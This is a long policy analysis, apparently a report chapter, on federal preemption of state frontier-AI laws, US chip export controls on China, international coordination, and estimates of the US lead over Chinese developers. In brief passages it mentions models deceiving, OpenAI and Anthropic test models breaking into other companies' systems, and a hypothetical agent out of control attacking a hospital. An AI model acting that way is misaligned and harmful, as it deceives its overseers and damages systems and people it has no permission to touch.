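Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argues that companies need consistent rules in all 50 states. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a panel on 1 December he cited online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they can use to do so. He also warned that small businesses might leave states where compliance is too hard.

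His association counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. It also estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure rests on the association's own assumptions. The estimate depends heavily on a forecast of adoption and comes from an interested party, so it is weak evidence.

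The conflicts Schruers describes are real, but they come mostly from laws on AI use and online services, which both the June draft and the July bill would largely leave to the states. The three frontier laws are unusually similar, and their heaviest duties apply to companies that can easily afford lawyers.

A better argument for uniform frontier rules is that some risks are national. A model that helps someone make a pathogen in Ohio threatens people in every state. The federal government also has access to classified information about weapons that no state has, and a federal office that received every incident report could notice patterns that three state offices would miss. If each state had its own agency, all 50 would compete for the few people with the expertise to judge frontier models. California's legislature also now sets rules for models used by Texans, who cannot vote there. Even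 Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

### The case for state experimentation

States can usually act faster than Congress. Utah, for example, passed an AI disclosure law in 2024 and updated it a year later to cover mental health chatbots. Members of Congress cited this example in a letter opposing preemption (Office of Congresswoman Doris Matsui, 2025). At the December panel, Fiefia called the states "laboratories of democracy" and said "three years is a lifetime in AI" when discussing a three-year ban.

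The FRONTIER Act is good evidence for letting states experiment. Its sponsors first used California's reporting deadline, then switched to the one that New York and Illinois had chosen. They also added a register of developers, as those two states had, and counted some cases of deception by a model as incidents, as the state laws do. If Congress had barred stricter state laws two years earlier, it would have had much less to copy.

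State experiments are more useful for designing legal duties than for showing that those duties reduce catastrophic risk. States can learn whether companies can meet a 72-hour reporting deadline and whether the reports are useful, but not which law best prevents a disaster that has never happened. Because models cross state borders, no state can serve as a control group.

### If the federal duties expire or go unenforced

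The worst outcome for safety advocates would be a ban on state rules that remains in force when there are no working federal rules. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* objects on these grounds to the June draft, saying it would leave oversight to a federal government that has repeatedly failed to act.

Under the June draft, CAISI's authority and the ban on state rules would both have ended after three years, Roll Call reports. Federal supervision of the auditors could therefore have ended just as states regained their powers, and states would have had to restart enforcement after three years without practice. The sponsors' summary of the July bill mentions no end date for preemption. Without one, that problem would not arise, but states would remain barred until Congress changed the law.

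Non-enforcement is a greater danger under the July bill, because an administration that disliked audits could refuse to license auditors and write weak rules, and the ban on state rules would still apply. State attorneys general could sue, but this would be only a partial safeguard, because the states could not license auditors or write the missing rules.

A court might also strike down the federal duties but leave the ban on state laws in place. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the July bill posted on an online forum, calls it a "bold bet" to displace named state laws when the federal version might not survive court review.

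How much this should worry advocates depends on how likely federal enforcement is. Suppose the state laws are worth 10 points, and the federal duties are worth 25 if the government enforces them and nothing if it does not. Under a floor, the state laws still provide their 10 points when federal enforcement fails. Suppose also that a campaign for a ceiling has a 50% chance of success and a campaign for a floor has a 20% chance. The expected gain from each campaign is its chance of success multiplied by the improvement over the present 10 points.

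| Chance of federal enforcement | Value of a ceiling | Value of a floor | Expected gain, ceiling | Expected gain, floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 15 | 19 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 12.5 | 17.5 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| 40% | 10 | 16 | 0 | 1.2 |

A federal floor is always better than a ceiling once it passes, but a ceiling is easier to pass. That makes the ceiling the better bill to campaign for if the chance of enforcement is 60%, but not if it is 50%. Advocates who disagree only about how likely the government is to enforce the law could therefore reasonably support different bills.

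Congress could reduce the risk by making preemption conditional. State laws could stay in force until the federal rules are final and licensed auditors are working. Preemption could then end automatically if a court strikes down the federal duties or Congress stops funding the office. Companies would get a single set of rules later and with less certainty, but they would have a reason to want the federal system to work.

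## US export controls on AI chips

The Commerce Department has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 to slow AI developers there. Congress may write parts of these controls into law in December 2026. Most supporters of the controls want to preserve an American military and economic lead. Some people who worry about catastrophic risk also support them, hoping that a lead would give American developers time to make their systems safe.

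### How a chip control works

Commerce starts with a performance threshold. It scores a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its score is:

990 × 16 ≈ 15,800

An exporter needs a licence to send China a data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more. Commerce also restricts some smaller chips with high performance per square millimetre. It added this density test in 2023 to stop Chinese companies getting round the threshold by buying many small chips instead, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023).

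A fixed threshold encourages chipmakers to design products that fall just below it. Reuters' *Nvidia scores US export licence win* (2025) reports that Nvidia tailored its H20 chip to the Chinese market to comply with the rules. The H20 scores about 2,370, just below the 2,400 at which a stricter density limit begins. But its memory is faster than the H100's, and memory speed matters a great deal for running a finished model.

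For a chip above the threshold, the outcome of a licence application depends largely on the review policy. Officials refuse almost all applications under a presumption of denial and grant almost all under a presumption of approval. Case-by-case review has no default outcome, so it gives an administration the most discretion.

Commerce can also bar particular buyers by putting them on its Entity List. A listed company needs a licence even for American goods that other companies in the same country can buy without one. Its owners may try to avoid this by setting up a new company, so the chip rules also take into account where a buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered.

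TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and an ordinary export rule would not cover chips that never pass through the United States. The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to certain foreign goods made with American technology, software or equipment. A shipment of advanced chips from Taiwan to the Singapore branch of a Beijing company therefore needs an American licence. Foreign suppliers have a strong reason to comply, since the Commerce Department could cut them off from American technology too.

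### From the 2022 rules to the H200 licences

The Commerce Department issued the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. A year later it tightened the thresholds and extended licensing requirements to 43 countries, mainly to stop traders from sending chips to China through third countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023).

In its last week, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, except to 18 close allies. The rule capped the number of chips that most other countries could easily buy. It also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models (Mondaq, *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*, 2025). In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

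The Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and reversed the ban in July. In December, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which is roughly six times as powerful, in return for 25% of the sale price. He said this would cut demand for Chinese chips and so keep American firms ahead, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers want disclosure of license reviews for Nvidia H200 chip sales* (2025).

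A January 2026 rule moved applications to export Nvidia's H200 chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Exporters must show that a sale will not reduce the chip production capacity available to American customers. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026).

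On 19 November 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published normally confidential licensing records. Since December 2025, exporters had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China. By May, the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 of them, or about a quarter, as Mathur (2026) reports in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*. The approvals covered Nvidia's H200 and a similar chip from AMD.

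About 31% of the AI chips the US approved for China were for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, all of which are on the Pentagon's list of companies allegedly backed by the Chinese military. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, doubted that the Commerce Department had done any serious national security review. The department replied that the January rule imposes significant security requirements, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026).

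None of the approved chips had shipped as of May. In July Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce official, told Mast's committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* reports that ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000. Beijing caused much of the delay, because its planning agency must approve each purchase and makes companies keep most of their licensed chips outside the mainland. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping the H200 to China.

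### Overseas data centres and Megaspeed

Until November 2026 the rules mostly covered the movement of chips, so a developer in Beijing could rent a cluster in Malaysia and train a model without importing anything. Under the interim rule of 16 November, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will provide more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country.

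That is the capacity of about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The limit is low enough to prevent frontier training. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a realistic rate during training, then 750 of them would need more than ten years to reach the 10²⁶ operations at which US bills typically define a frontier model:

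750 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second

10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 330 million seconds, or 10.6 years

The limit applies to one data centre or a group of linked ones. A company could apparently rent 700 chips at each of ten unconnected sites without exceeding it. The chips would be enough to serve many users, but training one large model across the sites would be hard because the chips have to exchange data constantly.

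Under the rule, a data centre also needs authorisation if it starts providing restricted access with chips it already has, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that already provide such access have 90 days to get a licence. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that if a data centre refuses to supply information about its customers, Commerce presumes that the supplier knew of the forbidden use.

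Exports of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence for any customer, except American companies that report monthly. The rule also formally repeals the diffusion rule, including its control on model weights. Officials will review case by case any applications to supply data centres that serve Chinese customers, so they could make the rule much looser without changing its text.

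The rule has already had some effect. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI cancelled a $150 million lease of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are a generation newer than the H200. Samsung and TSMC also paused some shipments to Chinese customers, because the rule requires licences for advanced chips designed by Chinese companies and made abroad.

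The effect of export controls depends heavily on enforcement, as the Megaspeed case shows. Megaspeed, a Singapore company and major Nvidia customer, faced allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China, but the Commerce Department did not add it to the Entity List until November 2026. The listing makes it harder for Megaspeed to buy new chips but does not recover those it already has. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats have opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia holdings associated with the family of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick influenced his decisions.

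### Does compute limit Chinese developers?

The safety argument for chip controls depends on four claims: compute limits what AI can do, China cannot replace the chips it loses, slowing China's AI development gives the United States time, and Americans will use that time for safety work. If any of these is false, the controls might still help the US military, but they would do much less to prevent a catastrophe.

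Chinese developers act as if compute limits them. According to a transcript that DeepSeek has not confirmed as authentic, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that he wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and received 16,000. Tom's Hardware also reports that DeepSeek repeatedly failed to train its R2 model on Huawei chips and went back to Nvidia's.

The best evidence on the other side also comes from DeepSeek. Its December 2024 technical report on the V3 model describes training on 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 rules. The run took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the frontier threshold in US bills, yet the model performed close to the leading American models of the time in DeepSeek's own tests. Good engineering can make up for a lot of missing compute. But American developers can use the same methods on many more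 chips, so efficiency alone does not remove their advantage.

Strong Chinese models may show that compute matters less than supporters of the controls believe, or that Chinese developers have got enough American chips by renting them, smuggling them or buying them before sales were restricted. Researchers would need to know which chips trained each model to tell which explanation is right, and a developer that used smuggled chips has a strong reason to hide it.

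### Can China replace the chips?

Public figures for Huawei's output are indirect and not very reliable. In July 2025 John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, put the year's production at 200,000 chips, compared with more than 14 million AI processors that American companies planned to deploy. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* notes that his figure assumed no growth from the year before. According to the DeepSeek transcript, Huawei's capacity for 2026 is about 750,000 chips, shared among all Chinese AI companies.

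Even if each of those 750,000 chips matched an H100, a generous assumption, they would equal only about 4% of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that Stanford HAI counted worldwide. Part of Huawei's earlier progress may have depended on foreign factories. According to Reuters' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*, Moolenaar wrote that Huawei's gains came from a chip it had obtained illegally from Taiwanese and Korean suppliers through shell companies, and that its next chip would be worse. He was arguing against the H200 sales, so his claims need independent confirmation.

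Smuggling is even harder to measure. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. This range is too wide to establish whether smuggling is a minor or major source of China's supply.

| Source of chips | Approximate number | Evidence |
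|---|---|---|
| Huawei's capacity in 2026 | 750,000 | Unconfirmed transcript |
| Licensed H200s and AMD equivalents | 880,000 approved, few delivered | Commerce records, testimony and news reports |
| Smuggling in 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand | Estimate by Grunewald and Fist |
| Rented chips abroad | Unknown | News reports of single deals |

The table suggests that US licensing decisions could affect China's supply of advanced chips more than anything Huawei does in the next year or two. The licences Commerce had approved by May would have given China more than twice the supply it could expect from Huawei alone in 2026. China probably cannot replace American chips soon if Washington keeps refusing to sell them.

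### How much time would the controls buy?

A rough calculation helps here. In May 2025 the United States had about five times as much AI cluster performance as China. If China's total doubled every six months, as training compute for notable models has, it would reach that American level after:

log₂(5) × 6 months ≈ 2.3 × 6 ≈ 14 months

On the same assumptions, a policy that doubled China's compute would shorten the gap by six months. These figures could be much too high or too low. China's own chip production may grow more slowly than assumed, which would lengthen the gap. Beijing could also give most of China's chips to one developer while American chips are divided among several rival companies. The leading developers in each country would then be closer in compute than the two countries are overall.

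Chinese developers can also catch up without chips, by reading published American research and training their models on the outputs of American ones. If they stole a frontier model's weights, they could eliminate a 14-month lead at once. Unless American developers have good security, the controls might delay them very little.

### Would Americans use the time for safety?

This is the weakest part of the argument, though there is one encouraging precedent. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent months testing its safety before releasing it in March 2023, when no competitor had released a comparable model. But during those months OpenAI also launched ChatGPT, which set off much of the race that followed.

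Even with a large US lead in compute in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both ran tests in which their models broke into other companies' systems. American frontier developers compete mainly with one another, so holding China back does little to relieve the pressure on them. It may even speed them up, because the January rule protects chip supplies for American customers, and a chip that does not go to Tencent may go to a frontier developer in California.

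Politicians who support the controls mostly want to use the time gained for purposes other than AI safety. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House China committee, said that the controls "buy us critical time in a race we can't afford to lose". In Semafor's *Debatable* (2025), he proposed using that time to invest in research, energy, training and manufacturing and to reform immigration. The AI OVERWATCH Act would require an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". The bill's June text lists six subjects for the strategy, and the safety of American models is not among them.

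Chip controls can make a safety policy possible but cannot replace one. They would reduce catastrophic risk more if Congress also passed audit requirements or emergency powers. Officials could then use those laws to insist on caution, and the chip controls would reduce their fear that China would overtake the United States.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act

The AI OVERWATCH Act would write limits on chip sales into statute, so a president could not lift them by changing a rule. The bill's fullest public wording is in Mast (2026), *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which he offered in June for the House version of the annual defence bill (NDAA). The amendment treats data-centre chips differently depending on how powerful they are.

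| Chip | Approximate TPP score | Treatment in the June text |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,370 | Licence, after 30 days' notice to Congress |
| H200 | 15,800 | Licence, after 30 days' notice to Congress |
| Blackwell B200 | 36,000 | Commerce must refuse every licence |

The ban covers chips that score 21,000 or more, and any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 that scores 4,800 or more, so Nvidia could not design a new chip for China that scores between the two limits. The H20 needs a licence because the text adds a test for memory speed.

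The June text would cancel all existing licences for covered chips going to China. Commerce would then refuse new ones until 14 days after it sent Congress the victory strategy. The subsection that requires the strategy sets no deadline, so the administration could end this pause quickly or let it run for years.

After that, Commerce would have to send Congress each proposed licence and certify that the government has no information that the buyer has supported, or will support, China's military or intelligence services. Officials could hardly certify this for a company on the Pentagon's list. Congress could also block a sale through a joint resolution, but the president could veto it.

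Negotiators have since revised the bill, and accounts of the ban differ. *Tech* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) describes a July Senate version with an 18-month ban on the most advanced chips. Lau and colleagues describe the ban in the November revision as permanent, while Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reports that the bill would block sales of Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months. The White House added provisions on Chinese access to overseas data centres, according to *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times).

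The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act, which addresses chip smuggling, on 26 March 2026, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). As Eastland describes it, the current version would make the Commerce Department require that exported advanced chips have a way to track their location or monitor inventory.

One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a signal from a trusted server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, and no signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres a millisecond, so a round trip takes at least 17 milliseconds. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds cannot be in Shenzhen. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is there, because a busy network can also cause delay, so officials would treat it as a reason to inspect. Location checks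 would not detect a Chinese company that rents a chip in Singapore and uses it remotely, which only a rule on remote access can address.

As of 3 December, negotiators needed only the approval of Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, to include both bills and the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment in the final NDAA. Eastland's sources expected the text within days, but the provisions can still change until Congress publishes and passes it. In 2025 Nvidia led a lobbying effort, with White House support, that removed the GAIN AI Act from the NDAA. That act would have given American customers first claim on advanced chips.

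### Industry's objections

Nvidia and AMD argue that broad restrictions would push China to develop its own chips faster, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, made the same argument in 2025 for selling the H20 to China. The argument has some merit, because Chinese chip designers need customers, and every developer that moves from Nvidia's software to Huawei's makes Huawei's more attractive to others.

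Huawei already seems to have more demand than it can meet. If the DeepSeek transcript is genuine, Huawei supplied only 8% of what one customer wanted, so some extra imports would be unlikely to leave it with unsold chips. The Chinese government also promotes domestic chips regardless of US policy. It has barred state-funded data centres from using foreign AI chips, and it limited H200 imports even after the United States allowed them. More American sales might still reduce Chinese investment in domestic chips over a decade, but they would give Chinese developers better chips immediately.

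The companies also object to losing a large market. Nvidia earned $4.6 billion from the H20 in one quarter in early 2025, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that its lead could slip without Chinese sales. This objection would be serious if the loss forced Nvidia to cut research, but the company does not seem short of money for research, since it added $150 billion to its share buyback programme in September 2026.

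Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia has since weakened that argument by announcing that it will require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track where processors are for US government audits. Customers may still dislike tracking. Chinese officials have already accused Nvidia of putting backdoors in the H20, which the company denies, and a law requiring tracking would make such suspicions harder to answer.

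As a compromise, Moolenaar has suggested that Commerce allow sales of chips only slightly better than the best China can mass-produce, instead of setting a fixed threshold. Nvidia could then compete with Huawei without giving Chinese developers a big jump in performance. But Commerce would need accurate information about Huawei's factories. It would also have to limit the number of chips sold as well as their quality, since developers can make up for slower chips by buying more.

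## Why other countries affect what US rules achieve

Chip controls are meant to slow developers in another country. Most other US measures bind only developers at home, and events abroad can undo part of their effect in four ways:

- Harm crosses borders: a model trained abroad injures people in the United States.
- Development moves: a company trains its models in another country to avoid a US rule.
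- A rival catches up: foreign developers keep working while American ones slow down.
- Open-weight models spread: someone abroad publishes a model with the abilities that Washington was trying to restrict.

Some US measures depend little on other countries. If a rule requires OpenAI to report an incident within 72 hours, American courts can enforce it because the company's staff and records are within their reach. No foreign government has to agree. But a pause in development lasting several years achieves much less if developers elsewhere continue.

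| Problem | US measures it weakens most | US measures it leaves largely intact |
|---|---|---|
| Harm crosses borders | Audits and stop powers, which rarely reach a foreign developer | Better computer security and other defences at home |
| Development moves abroad | Expensive approval rules, long pauses, bans | Incident reports, chip controls |
| A rival catches up | Long pauses, bans | Incident reports, audits, short suspensions |
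| Foreign open-weight models spread | Limits on who may use a model, orders to withdraw one | Security and monitoring inside American companies |

### Harm from foreign models

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that companies often develop AI systems in one country and deploy them in others, so harm can occur far from the developer. If a careless developer in Beijing lost control of an AI agent, the agent could attack a hospital in Ohio, and American audits would not have reduced that risk.

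US rules would still reduce the danger from American models, for foreigners as well as Americans. But every government has a reason to regulate too little, because its own companies bear the cost while other countries share the benefit. Economists call these effects on other countries externalities. Defences are an exception, since a hospital that secures its network is itself safer from attacks by any country's models.

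### Would companies leave?

Lancieri's *AI regulation* models the problem as a three-step game. First, a government decides whether to regulate companies' conduct at home. The companies then either comply or try to escape through another jurisdiction, depending on how badly the rule would hurt their business. Finally, the government either tolerates the escape or extends its rules across borders. The model explains why a company might leave but doesn't show how often companies do.

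There is no well-known case of a frontier developer moving its headquarters or its training abroad to avoid a safety law. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have stayed in California since SB 53 took effect, although complying with that law costs them little. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in May 2023 that the company might leave Europe if it could not comply with the planned EU rules, but he took this back within days. Companies more often withhold a product, as Meta did in 2024 when it kept some of its Llama models out of the EU but left its researchers where they were.

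Harsher rules have made companies move. When China banned bitcoin mining in 2021, many miners shipped their computers to Kazakhstan and the United States within months. Chinese AI developers responded to US chip controls by renting chips in Southeast Asia. In both cases the rule threatened the whole activity, and moving was fairly easy. An annual audit would threaten a developer much less, but a ban on training frontier models might cause one to leave.

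Leaving the United States to avoid its rules would be difficult, because a developer would need tens of thousands of chips, a large power supply and staff willing to emigrate. The Commerce Department could refuse to license the export of the chips. Congress could also apply its safety rules to any model sold in the United States, so moving would not help unless the company gave up its American customers.

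Rules for cloud providers are easier to escape, since a customer only has to rent from a provider the rules don't cover. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposes that US cloud companies check their customers, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. It also recommends that the US government persuade other countries to adopt similar rules.

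### Which rules benefit from international agreement

Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, examined nine policy areas to find where countries gain most from acting together. They used four criteria:

- cross-border externalities, when one country's AI affects people in another
- regulatory arbitrage, when companies move to places with weaker rules
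- uneven governance capacity, when some governments lack the expertise to regulate
- interoperability, when incompatible national standards divide markets or make safety measures less effective

| Policy area | What it covers | Benefit of international action |
|---|---|---|
| Compute-provider oversight | Checks on who rents computing power | Strong |
| Content provenance | Ways to show where an image or text came from | Strong |
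| Model evaluations | Tests of what models can do | Strong |
| Incident monitoring | Collecting reports of failures and harm | Strong |
| Risk management protocols | Developers' procedures for handling risk | Strong |
| Data privacy | Protection of personal information | Lower or mixed |
| Data provenance | Records of where training data came from | Lower or mixed |
| Chip distribution | Who can get AI chips | Lower or mixed |
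| Bias mitigation | Preventing unfair treatment of groups | Lower or mixed |

*What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, a summary by the Centre for Future Generations, one of the organisations involved, concludes that governments can handle the last four areas nationally or with less coordination.

A national rule can be useful on its own even when international action would help a lot, so Congress can start alone and add partners later. A US incident-reporting system, for example, would have covered OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face without any foreign help. If other countries shared their reports, American officials could also learn about a failure in London before a similar one happened in California.

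The framework is less helpful for deciding whether to pause AI development. None of its nine areas is a limit on development, and none of its four criteria directly measures the risk that a rival will overtake a country that regulates. Rivalry may also help explain the result for chips, since a country gains nothing from an agreement to deny it chips.

International rules also have drawbacks, because they limit national sovereignty, reduce experimentation and can take a long time to negotiate, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Chatham House (2026), a British foreign policy institute, thinks the main countries' interests differ too much for better summits to solve the problem, though limited cooperation in narrow areas is possible. It suggests that rapid progress may have to wait until the consequences of doing nothing become too serious. The US government might make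 cooperation harder still. Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the White House was drafting plans to make countries choose between the American and Chinese sides.

### How quickly a rival would catch up

The effect of a slowdown on the US lead depends on the size of the lead and on how fast each side is moving. Suppose the United States is L months ahead. American developers work at pace s and the rival at pace r, where 1 is full pace. After t months, the remaining lead is:

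L + st − rt

The rival draws level when this reaches zero:

t = L ÷ (r − s)

A rival catches up with the US only if it is developing AI faster than the US is. The time this takes is the US lead divided by the difference between the two countries' paces. If the US has a four-month lead and the rival continues at full pace, halving the US pace gives 4 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 8 months before the rival draws level. A full stop gives 4 ÷ (1 − 0) = 4 months.

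| US pace | Time to draw level, 4-month lead | Time to draw level, 7-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 200 months | 350 months |
| 75% | 16 months | 28 months |
| 50% | 8 months | 14 months |
| 0% | 4 months | 7 months |

If audits slowed American developers by 2%, a rival seven months behind would need 29 years to catch up (top row). Fear of China is therefore a poor reason to oppose audits, unless opponents can show that audits slow development by much more than 2%.

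If the rival works at full pace, American developers will fall behind once their total delay exceeds their lead. Working at half pace for fourteen months delays them by seven months, as much as stopping for seven months would. Amodei makes the same point in an essay quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, arguing that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than their lead.

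A review before release would reduce the US lead less than it may seem to. Under Gottheimer's bill, the NSA could take up to 60 days to examine a model. If developers could train the next model in the meantime, every release would be about two months late, but the delays would not add up, so the US lead in released models would shrink by two months in total. A 45-day emergency suspension would reduce the lead even less, because it would normally affect only one company.

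### How large is the lead?

Estimates of the US lead over China vary partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI compares countries on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. On that index, Chinese models trailed the leading American models by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Epoch AI also compares open-weight models with closed ones, whose weights the developer keeps private. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind. American developers publish open-weight models too, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and some Chinese models are closed, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The four-month figure therefore doesn't measure the gap between China and the United States, though people often treat it as if it did. It helps estimate when anyone will be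 able to download a given capability, but the gap between the countries matters more for a pause.

The US government's estimate is slightly longer. In May 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI treats models like students taking an exam, and estimates each model's ability θ and each task's difficulty δ from the results. The model's chance of solving the task is:

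p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

DeepSeek's choice of tests made its model look closer to the frontier. CAISI found that on those tests V4 was about level with American models released two months earlier. DeepSeek's own technical paper put the gap at three to six months, according to CFR, an American foreign policy research group. CAISI has an interest in showing that America leads, but it chose its tests before seeing the results, and some are not public, so developers could not easily prepare for those.

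The gap also varies by subject. DeepSeek V4 nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics but scored 32% on a set of difficult hacking challenges, compared with GPT-5.5's 71%. The hacking result matters more for catastrophic risk than the average does.

Later estimates are mostly similar. CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable as a US model from December 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch AI estimate that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

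| Comparison | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and US models, 2023–2025 | 7 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight and closed models, from January 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models | About 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 and US models | About 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI, cited by Tom's Hardware |

Tom's Hardware suggests that the gap could grow to nine months because of the November chip rule and stronger defences against copying. This estimate is rougher because it starts from a figure for open-weight models and applies it to Chinese models.

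Even a perfect test would leave some doubt about how many months Chinese models trail American ones. Suppose a Chinese model released in September is better than an American model from January but worse than one from April. It is five months behind if measured against the April model and eight if measured against the January model. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to draw a smooth trend through each country's results and measure the distance between the two trends, as CAISI does.

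Public tests may also understate the lead, since companies use some models internally before releasing them. A high score can exaggerate a model's general ability. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that the Chinese model is probably narrower than the American models it approaches on benchmarks, and that many developers buy training data for the tests where they lag.

A reasonable estimate of the overall US lead over China is six to eight months. That is about half the 14 months that the two countries' computing power suggests, perhaps because Chinese developers rent chips, use them efficiently and learn from American models. It is also less than the year that Marsh thinks Plan B requires.

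### When the rival copies the leader

The formula treats the rival's pace as independent of the American pace, but followers learn from leaders, partly through distillation (training a model on a better one's outputs). On 8 September 2026, the FBI, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of aggressively distilling American models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Several Chinese laboratories deny that their progress depends on distillation.

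Suppose half of the rival's progress comes from its own work and half from copying, and that copying slows in proportion to the US pace. The rival's pace is then:

r = 0.5 + 0.5s

If American developers halve their pace, the rival's pace falls to 0.75 of its original level. With a four-month lead to close, the rival draws level after 4 ÷ (0.75 − 0.5) = 16 months, compared with eight if it did no copying. If American developers stop completely, it needs eight months instead of four, so in this example copying has the same effect as doubling the lead.

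This is probably too optimistic about a complete halt to US development, because Chinese developers could still copy the American models already available. They might continue at nearly full pace until they caught up. After that they would have no one to copy and might slow down, so catching up would not mean they could quickly pull ahead.

Chinese developers do not stay near the top for long unless they release new models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index of model intelligence in July 2026, but it had fallen to ninth by mid-September as American companies released new models. The drop is consistent with Chinese developers following the frontier, but it does not show how much they copy, and American developers were also releasing models more often.

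The United States can influence how much a rival copies from American models. American developers can block suspicious accounts and hide their models' step-by-step reasoning, and Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic strengthened its defences in October. Anthropic argues that how fast a rival advances also depends on American choices about compute, and warns against making it easier for China to catch up. Anthropic would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, but its argument does not depend on its motives.

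Marsh notes that a developer has less reason to build more advanced models if it expects them to be stolen soon. Better security could therefore preserve the US lead but encourage American companies to race harder. It could also make AI progress harder for outsiders to see.

The formula also assumes that each side's pace stays constant. CFR suggests that the gap may be widening because American companies use AI to develop their next models. If so, a pause would set the United States back by more than the length of the pause, because American companies would also lose some of this acceleration. Chinese developers could speed up in the same way once their models were good enough.

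### Foreign open-weight models

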